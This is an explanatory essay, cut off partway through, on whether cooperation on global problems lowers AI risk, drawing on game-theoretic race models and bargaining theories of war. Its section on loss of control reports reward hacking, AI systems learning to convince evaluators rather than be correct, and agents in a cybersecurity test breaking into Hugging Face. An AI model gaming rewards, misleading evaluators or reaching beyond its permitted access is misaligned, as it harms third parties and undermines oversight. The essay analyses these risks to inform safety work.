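# Human cooperation on global problems as a route to lowering the risk from advanced AI

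## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Some writers on artificial intelligence think the danger from future AI systems depends partly on how well the states and companies that build them get along. Rivals who distrust each other have reasons to build powerful AI quickly and skimp on safety checks, and rival states may even go to war over it. If that is right, anything that makes rivals more willing to cooperate could also make AI less dangerous, including unrelated work on pandemics, climate change or nuclear weapons. The idea goes back at least to Brian Tomasik's essay *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), in which he suggested that people comparing charities might take this effect into account.

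Set out step by step, the argument has four premises:

1. Rivalry over the gains from AI raises the risks of war and of careless development.
2. Rivals can agree on restraint and keep to it.
3. Work on cooperation in general, or on other global problems, makes such an agreement likelier, and does so in time.
4. The benefit exceeds the costs and compares well with the alternatives.

The conclusion is that people who want to lower the risk from AI have good reason to work on cooperation, even on issues unrelated to AI.

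The practical conclusion depends on which of these premises someone accepts. A person who accepts the first two but doubts the third should work on agreements about AI directly, and leave climate talks to people who care about the climate. A person who doubts the second might prefer to help the more careful side stay ahead, or to fund technical research that makes AI safer whoever builds it. The condition "in time" also matters a good deal, because trust between great powers may take decades to build and the AI in question may arrive much sooner.

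### Advanced AI and loss of control

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, including AI research. Much of the literature calls it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Superintelligence is AI far beyond that level. The definition of advanced AI includes AI research because a system that can do it can help build its own successor, which may be even better at AI research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how this loop could lead to an "intelligence explosion", with superintelligence following soon after AGI. They add that the early stages have arguably begun, given how much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents. Some analysts infer that the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate all the others, which makes being first seem so valuable.

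The predicted date for this has quickly moved closer. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect it within a decade, and a few say it has already happened. As of December 2026, the leading systems work as agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

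Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Definitions differ slightly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment that governments commissioned from independent experts, includes only cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, uses the looser phrase "no clear path to regaining control" and also includes cases where people passively cede control without any system having resisted them.

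According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the more active kind would require AI systems to have both the ability to undermine human control and a propensity to use it, and people would have to deploy them where they had enough access to do harm.

The propensity is the least intuitive of these. Developers do not write out an AI system's behaviour line by line. They train the system by rewarding outputs that score well, and it can end up pursuing something they did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. In one experiment, a team trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the team moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. These were harmless failures in weak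 systems. The worry is about the same kind of failure in a system that can plan. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has more resources, so such a system could resist people without being hostile to them.

How likely this is remains very uncertain. Some experts think that human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that AI systems could not yet operate on their own for long enough to cause loss of control, and that they showed the relevant behaviour mainly in laboratories. Part of that assessment is now out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rendall and colleagues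 cite the case as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The break-in fell well short of loss of control, which would have been irreversible, but it happened outside a laboratory exercise, to a company that had no part in the test.

### Who would cooperate, and on what

Cooperation on AI includes limits on how fast developers train new systems, joint research on safety, and inspections. Cooperation in general is broader and vaguer, and includes trade, working institutions, a record of kept promises, and a willingness to believe the other side. Many people favour cooperation on AI without having a view on cooperation in general. Premise 3, which depends on spillover, sets the proposal apart. Spillover is an effect by which cooperation on one problem makes cooperation on another easier.

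It also matters whether the rivals are companies or states. Companies in one country are subject to the same government, which can pass a safety law and punish a firm that breaks it. States have no such authority above them, and Rendall and colleagues point out that regulation, which can sometimes stop competitors from cutting corners, is hard to apply outside the borders of a sovereign state. Fear of foreign rivals can also become a reason not to restrain companies at home. Critics of AI regulation in the United States, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Companies can still make the first move. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, begin from the September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep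 up.

A race is a competition in which each side develops AI as fast as it can because it fears the other will get there first. American companies are clearly competing, but observers dispute whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that they are, because they see neither the secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race nor clear public signs that China is trying to get there first. They warn, however, that American talk of a race could provoke one. On their reading, the two states would be cooperating to prevent a race, which is easier than ending one.

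### The race as a game

Premises 1 and 2 seem to conflict. If rivalry is strong enough to make people careless with a technology that could kill them, why would the same people agree to hold back? Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a precise way to ask this.

Suppose two sides, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100 to whoever builds advanced AI first. Each chooses once whether to race or pause, without knowing the other's choice. Pausing means building slowly enough to be safe, so one side still wins even if both pause. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins with probability 0.9. Losing is worth 0, and if anyone races, there is a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves both sides with 0.

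If both pause, each has an expected payoff of half of 100, or 50. If both race, each still has an even chance, but only in the 85% of cases without a disaster, so each gets 0.5 × 0.85 × 100 = 42.5. A lone racer gets 0.9 × 0.85 × 100 = 76.5, and the side that paused gets 0.1 × 0.85 × 100 = 8.5. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 50, 50 | 8.5, 76.5 |
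| **A races** | 76.5, 8.5 | 42.5, 42.5 |

A side's best reply is the choice that gives it the most, given what the other side does. If B pauses, A gets 50 by pausing and 76.5 by racing. If B races, A gets 8.5 by pausing and 42.5 by racing. A's best reply is therefore to race in both cases, and the same holds for B. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each is a best reply to the other, so neither side gains by changing its choice alone. The only equilibrium here is for both sides to race, which gives each 42.5, although each would have got 50 if both had paused.

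This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners who must each decide whether to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) ranks the game's four payoffs from highest to lowest: defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. The example fits this ranking, since 76.5 > 50 > 42.5 > 8.5.

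A is tempted to race because it takes most of the benefit and bears only part of the harm from the danger it creates. If A races while B holds back, A gains 26.5 and B loses 41.5, so together they are 15 worse off. Once A is racing, B adds no danger by racing too, because the 15% risk applies either way. If B held back, it would give up most of its chance of the prize without improving safety.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. It bases this figure on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as permanent loss of control, and on an older survey whose respondents gave a 31% chance of bad or extremely bad results. These surveys make 15% a reasonable number to try, but they don't measure the model's input, which is how much of the danger a race adds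 compared with a pause. In both the example and the paper's model, a pause removes the danger altogether, an assumption that favors the case for cooperation.

The game changes if the chance of disaster when anyone races is 50% and the other numbers stay the same. Mutual pausing is still worth 50 to each side, but a lone racer now gets only 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45. Two racers get 25 each, and a lone pauser gets 5. If B pauses, A does better to pause too, since 50 beats 45. If B races, A still does better to race, since 25 beats 5. This is a stag hunt, in which each side's best choice is to pause if it expects the other to pause, and to race if it does not. The name comes from two hunters who can bring down a stag together, or settle for a hare each if either doubts that the other will stay at his post. The game has two equilibria, mutual pausing and mutual racing, and both sides prefer the first.

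Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found the same divide in a more general model. Two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The first to build AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. Let x be the chance that a baseline country beats an accelerating one. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, that is, when the expected gain from jumping ahead exceeds the shared cost. When it is smaller, both countries can settle on the baseline or both on acceleration, and neither then wants to move alone. (The example differs slightly: its disaster wipes out the prize, where Abraham and colleagues subtract a fixed cost.)

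The label people give the AI race depends on how dangerous they think it is and how much they think the winner gains. The saying "if we don't build it, they will" has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, as a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong explains, despite its title, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, because they think it brings a severe risk of war and of loss of control.

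The difference matters for premise 3. In a stag hunt, each side needs only good reason to believe that the other will pause, and a history of kept agreements on other matters might provide some. In a prisoner's dilemma, that belief doesn't help, because a side that is certain its rival will pause still gets a higher payoff by racing (76.5 rather than 50). Cooperation then requires changing the payoffs, for example by penalizing racing or giving the loser a share of the prize.

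Goodwill could also change the payoffs, if it ran deep enough. The table gives a side 0 both when its rival wins safely and when there is a disaster, though few people would rate those outcomes equally. At the opposite extreme, if each side valued the other's safe victory as highly as its own, mutual pausing would be worth 100 to each, any outcome in which at least one side races would be worth 85, and neither would be tempted to race. Real rivals fall somewhere between these extremes. General cooperation could help by leading them to value each other's safe victory more, though that is much harder than building trust.

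The example leaves out half of premise 1, because A and B can race or pause but cannot fight. A state that has fallen behind and expects 8.5 may consider attacking the leader before it finishes.

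## How competition over wealth can lead to war

Many states want things that other states have, but most disputes over wealth end without fighting. War kills people, costs money and often ruins part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both could be better off agreeing in advance to roughly the division they expect the war to produce. Fearon (1995) built an influential theory around this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He argued that an explanation of war must show both that a state could gain by fighting and what stops the two sides from finding a settlement they both prefer.

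### Why a peaceful split usually exists

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Both therefore do better than war under any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 and B the rest.

This bargaining range is 20 wide because the war would cost the two sides a combined 20. In general, if the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability p, and the costs are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>. A change in military strength shifts the range but doesn't eliminate it. If A's chance of victory were 90%, A would demand more and B would concede more, and both would prefer any split that gave A between 80 and 100 to war.

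The result holds only if the two sides can divide the prize, do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and can agree on roughly how a war would go. Disagreement on this last point often makes bargaining difficult.

### Why bargaining fails

Leaders know things about their own forces and willingness to fight that their rivals don't. If B believes its chance of victory is 70% rather than 40%, it will demand at least 60. A still wants at least 50, so no split of 100 can satisfy both. The two sides could share what they know, but each has reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or to hide it for use in battle.

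Fearon gives the example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region. Japan would have ruined its plans by explaining them, and the Russians would have had no reason to believe mere announcements about the quality of the Japanese army.

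Private information is a poor explanation for some wars. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it learned more about what he wanted. Similarly, after a few years of a long civil war, the two sides often understand each other's strength well but keep fighting.

Fearon finds disputes over indivisible prizes, such as a throne, the least convincing of his three explanations for war, because states can usually pay each other or make concessions on other matters. Powell goes further, arguing that both sides could do better than war even without such deals. If A and B drew lots for the prize, with a 60% chance for A, they could expect 60 and 40, compared with 50 and 30 from war. But they have no way to bind themselves to the draw, so the loser could ignore the result and fight anyway.

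This is a commitment problem, which arises when a party cannot bind itself to a promise it will later have reason to break. Courts and police can often enforce such promises within a country, but no one can enforce them between states. The problem is most dangerous when the balance of power is about to change.

### A preventive war

Now suppose the prize yields 100 a year for ten years, or 1,000 in total. One war would permanently settle who owns it and would again cost each side 10. A's chance of winning is 60% in the first year and rises to 90% after that.

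If B fights at once, it can expect 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390. If it waits, A can give it at most 100 in the first year. The other nine years are worth 900, and by then A could expect 0.9 × 900 − 10 = 800 from a war. A won't settle for less than that, so B can get at most 100 from those years. B attacks because waiting is worth at most 200 to it, less than the 390 it can expect from fighting at once.

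Both sides would do better with a deal that gave A 60 a year and B 40 than with an immediate war. Over the ten years, the deal would give them 600 and 400, compared with 590 and 390 from war. But after the first year, A could expect only 540 more from keeping the deal and 800 from fighting. B can foresee this, so it has little reason to trust a promise from A to keep the deal.

Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by avoiding the fight. Here, a rise in A's chance of victory from 60% to 69% would be enough to cause a breakdown, because the war costs so little compared with the prize. A more destructive war would deter B. If war cost B more than 300, B would do better to take the first year's 100 and stay at peace, even if it expected nothing afterwards.

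A declining state may go to war even when neither side is greedy or misinformed. Fearon stresses that it needn't expect an attack; it may fight because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power and what it would mean for their Austrian ally in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon treats this as one of several causes of the First World War.

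This matters for the proposal to lower AI risk through cooperation, because B would still have a motive to fight even if A and B understood each other better. A slower rise in A's power could remove that motive. If A kept its chance of victory from rising above 65%, it could credibly promise B as much as 425 over the ten years, more than B could get by fighting. A would also gain from this limit, since it could give B 400 and keep 600, whereas war would leave it with 590.

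An advantage to striking first can cause a similar problem. Take the single prize of 100 again, and suppose that A has a 75% chance of victory if it attacks first but only 45% if B does. A now wants at least 65 to leave B alone, and B wants at least 45 to leave A alone, so no split can keep both from attacking. Fearon compares A and B to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight but can't trust each other not to shoot from behind. He doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused a war by itself. More plausibly, it narrows the range of safe agreements and leaves less room for mistakes.

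Fearon's remaining case is a dispute over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939, the Soviet Union asked Finland for some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

Most power shifts and most secrets don't lead to war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that whether a particular war breaks out is partly chance. The theory is therefore better at identifying what makes war more likely than at predicting wars.

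### The security dilemma and relative gains

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure and provoke them to respond. A state that builds missiles because it fears attack may frighten its neighbour into building more. AI can easily create this dilemma, because a system that helps a state defend its computer networks can also help it break into other people's. Fearon accepts that the security dilemma may foster arms races, but says it doesn't explain war by itself, since frightened states would do better to settle than to fight. The dilemma can still contribute to the shifts in power that make a settlement hard to keep. Powell adds that an arms race is expensive, and that a state may prefer one war to paying forever for the forces it needs to deter an attack.

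Rivals may also reject a deal that would make both richer. Suppose A and B each have an income of 100, and an agreement would raise A's to 130 and B's to 110. A's share of their combined income would rise from 50% to about 54%. If income buys weapons, B may later have to accept worse terms on everything else. This is the problem of relative gains, in which a state cares how much it gains compared with its rival. B need not be envious, and in Fearon's terms would not object to A's extra income if A could credibly promise never to use it against B.

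### Whether trade prevents war

Trade makes both sides richer, but rarely by the same amount, so it might cause conflict over relative gains. The better-known argument is that trade keeps the peace because war would interrupt it. In the first example, if each side also lost 5 in trade by going to war, the bargaining range would widen from 50–70 to 45–75.

Countries that trade more tend to fight each other less, but cause and effect are hard to separate, since friendly countries also trade more. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, has estimated that NATO membership raises long-run trade between two countries by 12% to 27%. To measure the effect of trade on peace, researchers need to study changes in trade that don't result from better relations.

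Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, found such changes in the history of transport. As aircraft improved, more of the world's trade went by air. *Trade and Income*, an earlier study using the same kind of comparison, explains that this helped pairs of countries more the shorter the air route between them was relative to the sea route. Geography fixed those differences before aircraft existed. In data on pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014, Feng and colleagues found that more trade made military conflict less likely and less intense. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* puts the effect at a roughly 30% lower probability of military conflict when trade between two countries doubles.

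That is a large effect, but it is relative to a probability that is already low for most pairs of countries. A weakness of the design is that better aircraft carry students, tourists and diplomats as well as goods, so some of the effect may come from contact between people rather than from trade.

In *Atlantic Trade and the Decline of Conflict in Europe*, Panza, Song and a colleague reach a similar conclusion about a much earlier period. They used changes in winds and tropical cyclones to isolate the effect of trade across the Atlantic between the mid-17th and early 19th centuries. They estimate that the growth of this trade lowered the likelihood of a new conflict within Europe by 14.35%, from 2.30% to just under 2%. One reason seems to be that wages rose and armies shrank.

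The evidence is less reassuring for the United States and China. Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, found that pairs of countries with stronger trade ties are less likely to enter military disputes, although the total number of disputes hasn't fallen since the Second World War. The link was clearest between democracies, and weak or absent when one of the two countries was authoritarian, as China is.

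Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, discuss research suggesting that trade supports peace only when states don't fear that their partners will cut them off. American export controls on advanced chips give China some reason to fear this. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* (2026) sorts news reports of hostile acts between governments by type and finds that over the past decade governments have increasingly used economic coercion instead of military confrontation.

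So trade probably lowers the risk of war, though perhaps not by much between these two countries. The evidence also comes from times when the balance of economic power usually changed slowly. Monteiro and Debs call large and rapid economic shifts in power "exceedingly rare", but advanced AI might produce one.

### How AI could upset the balance of power

Rendall and colleagues warn that a race to superintelligence carries three risks for the United States: China could win, the race could trigger a war, and people could lose control of the AI. Of these, Fearon's theory helps to explain the risk of war.

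When one economy grows a few percentage points faster than another, the two governments have decades to adjust, but an intelligence explosion could leave them only months. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance above 50% that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage if it alone developed superintelligence, meaning that no one could effectively constrain it. Other countries could not then hold it to its promises. This is an extreme form of the preventive war example, with A's chance of victory rising to nearly 100%.

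AI is also hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are often imprecise or wrong. Satellites can show a rival's data centres, but not the algorithms inside them. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had broken into its computers. Two governments could therefore each believe they would win.

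*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone else is to artificial general intelligence, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, replies in effect that speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners. Kreps's argument seems weakest on transparency. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make governments more secretive, in which case speed would leave them just as ignorant of each other's progress, with less time to think.

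The most alarming shift would affect nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to stop whatever survived a first strike. A state that believed a rival was about to gain either ability might be quick to use its nuclear weapons in a crisis. It might also let computers make some launch decisions, to be sure of retaliating in time. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for partly automating the decision to launch.

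Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again if it saw an intelligence explosion under way in a rival country.

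The dispute over Taiwan is a more familiar route to war. China claims the island, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. As with the Finnish islands, whoever controls the chip factories may gain power over much else. AI would raise the stakes in a conflict that both militaries already take seriously.

### Fearon's doubts about AI and nuclear deterrence

Fearon himself doubts that AI will overturn the balance between nuclear powers. In his chapter of the same collection, he argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. That wouldn't change if AI made the United States many times richer. Economic size helps a state win battles, but the outcome of a nuclear crisis depends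 more on how much risk each side will accept.

To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and no one could rehearse them under real conditions. The defender could make this harder by adding decoys and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Even perfect missile defence might not be enough, since a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities. Fearon is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons or spread distrust through propaganda.

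These arguments give strong reason to doubt that the United States and China would deliberately go to war over AI. In the preventive war example, B stayed at peace once war cost it more than 300. A nuclear war would cost both countries far more than almost any gain from AI could be worth.

Fearon's argument doesn't rule out a war that begins in fear. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, observes that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, and might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible. Fearon accepts part of this. He expects states to respond to AI with new weapons and postures that create new dangers, and he thinks mutual fear in an intense crisis is more likely to cause a nuclear first strike than a calculation that the strike would succeed. His argument also applies less strongly to places without nuclear weapons, such as Taiwan.

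Fearon's argument is weaker when it comes to superintelligence. He questions whether anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. The technical obstacles Fearon describes are still good reasons to think that a disarming strike would be very hard, but a far more capable system might find a way around them.

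### Whether abundance would ease conflict

Some writers expect AI to make war less likely by making everyone rich. Rendall and colleagues describe the hope that scarcity might largely stop causing conflict, but they also cite the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal, who argues that AI cannot end scarcity.

A larger prize doesn't by itself make peace more likely, because if war costs the same as before, that cost is smaller relative to the prize. But extra wealth matters less to people who already have a lot, and this could favor peace. Suppose B's satisfaction rises with the square root of its wealth, so that four times the wealth brings only twice the satisfaction. A 40% chance of the whole prize is then worth no more to B than a guaranteed 16% of it (0.4² = 0.16). In the preventive war example, that is 160 out of 1,000, even before subtracting the cost of fighting, so B would rather wait and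 accept the 200 that A could credibly leave it.

This works best for wealth that people want to spend on themselves. A government that wants wealth for security must still worry about how much its rival has, because abundance can't make each side stronger than the other. A government would also need some assurance that the winner will share. The forum post on AI and war argues that a share of the abundance, if the leading country could guarantee it, would be far more attractive than risking a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might eventually help states make binding commitments and monitor arms agreements. But that help may come too late, because B's reason to attack is strongest before A has the technology.

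## How rivalry makes AI developers less careful

Rivalry could also end in disaster without a war. A developer that fears losing may cut its tests short or release a system that nobody understands well, and people everywhere would bear the consequences. Each side had only two choices in the game of racing and pausing, but real developers can be careful to different degrees.

### Trading safety for speed

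*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of building a working AI rather than causing a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

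Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much worse it finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The table of racing and pausing was also based on an enmity of 1.

Suppose there are two teams, A and B, who know each other's capability, and A is ahead by 0.2. Call A's safety level s. To overtake A, B must choose a safety level just below s − 0.2, which would also be its chance of success. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − 0.2 to B. If B lets A win, A succeeds with probability s, and B values that success at 1 − e, so losing is worth s(1 − e). B prefers to let A win as long as

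s(1 − e) ≥ s − 0.2, which simplifies to s ≤ 0.2/e.

A wants to be as safe as it can without tempting B to overtake it, so it chooses a safety level of 0.2/e, or 1 (complete safety) if 0.2/e is more than 1. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1, as Armstrong and colleagues also find.

| Enmity | A's safety | B's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
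| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

At an enmity of 0.4, for example, B would get 0.3 by overtaking A and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by letting A win, so B gains nothing by cutting its precautions further. If A's lead were only 0.1, A's safety level would fall to 0.25 and the chance of disaster would rise to 75%.

This result supports the proposal to lower AI risk through cooperation, because A becomes more careful as enmity falls, even without a treaty or inspections. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technology or merging projects. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals, or because the technology would make the winner so strong that losing is dangerous. Better relations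 could do a lot to ease old grudges, but would do less to ease the fear of a country that might soon be able to dominate everyone else.

The model also assumes that precautions slow a team down and that teams know how much risk they are running. But some safety work makes a product better, since customers want AI that does what they ask. And a developer that badly underestimates the danger could be careless even without rivals.

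Adding teams usually makes the race worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and finds that the industry puts more of those resources into speed when the same total is spread over more companies. It also finds that if the market is large enough, companies keep racing even when they expect building artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off.

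### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also compare three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's. For two teams with an enmity of 1, where each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, the model gives a 0% chance of disaster if they know nobody's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if they know everyone's.

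A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has an even chance of winning. If it lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, but it adds a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain only just matches the loss, so the team has no reason to lower its safety level. A team that knows only its own capability lowers its safety level if it is weak, and the danger is greatest when both teams are weak, since one of them must win. When each team knows both capabilities, the danger comes from close races, which are more common than races between two weak teams.

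More information doesn't always raise the risk. If capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% when teams know no one's capability, 78% when each knows only its own, and 67% when they know everyone's.

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, and call a race more decisive if a small lead is more likely to bring victory. As a race becomes perfectly decisive, their model gives the same formula, lead divided by enmity. In less decisive races, states have less to gain by cutting corners and are usually more careful.

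Information about rivals' capabilities also has a different effect when luck helps determine who wins. A state that learns it is far behind may stop competing, while one that learns it is close may drop its precautions to get ahead. In one simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than secrecy until a lead of 0.2 in capability minus safety was enough to win about 77% of the time. Secrecy was safer when the same lead made winning more likely than that.

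They find Cold War examples in which accurate information about a rival could have prevented a race and in which it intensified one. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Accurate information might have prevented this race. The launch of the Sputnik satellite intensified competition by showing Americans that a rival they had underestimated was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower then gave new priority to a satellite programme he had been willing to let run late.

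These examples fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence for it. The history of the atomic bomb suggests how a race can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the path to a bomb was much clearer, and the United States was spending heavily and keeping its work secret. It later went ahead with the first nuclear test although some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a fear based on a calculation they had largely discredited.

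If AI follows the same course, developers will be most tempted to cut corners near the end, when the systems are also most dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies have more trouble keeping to a slower pace when they can hide their progress, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Companies might therefore need to see each other's progress to restrain a race, even though the same information would make an unrestrained race more dangerous.

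Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser can cause a disaster too, for instance while testing its technology. Each state then invests less in safety, because its own care is no longer enough to secure a good outcome. This seems closer to the situation with AI, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

### When safety research backfires

Safety research can make a race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a risky technology. At each stage, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. If it has learned enough, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states.

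In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can settle on waiting at first, then using the weaker version if the other state catches up. Below about 17%, they always use the most powerful version they have. Research that lowered the risk per use from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because both states would stop holding back. Only further improvements would bring the overall chance down again.

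An AI company might refuse to release a system it can't monitor, then release it once it has a monitoring method that works most of the time. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until the results are good enough to lower the risk substantially.

This is a reason to be careful about partial fixes, but it does little to justify giving up safety research. When enmity is high, states are willing to deploy the powerful version even if it is quite dangerous, so making it safer is more likely to help. Companies already releasing their best systems are in much the same position. Reducing enmity is more dependable in this model because it never raises the chance of disaster.

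Stafford and colleagues also question whether close races are the most dangerous. They find that a trailing state may gamble on a technology it barely understands if it badly wants to win and has a reasonable chance. The leader may then take more risks to finish before the trailing state causes a disaster. If the trailing state catches up, it can get the same performance more safely and may become more cautious. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a wide gap can't raise the danger in this way, because the more capable team always wins and a large lead lets it take more care.

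The two models differ on whether a large lead makes a race safe. In both models the danger grows with enmity, and this shared result matters most for cooperation.

### Evidence from an experiment and a survey

Direct evidence is harder to find. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a simple race in pairs. In each round they chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. Unsafe choices also raised a player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

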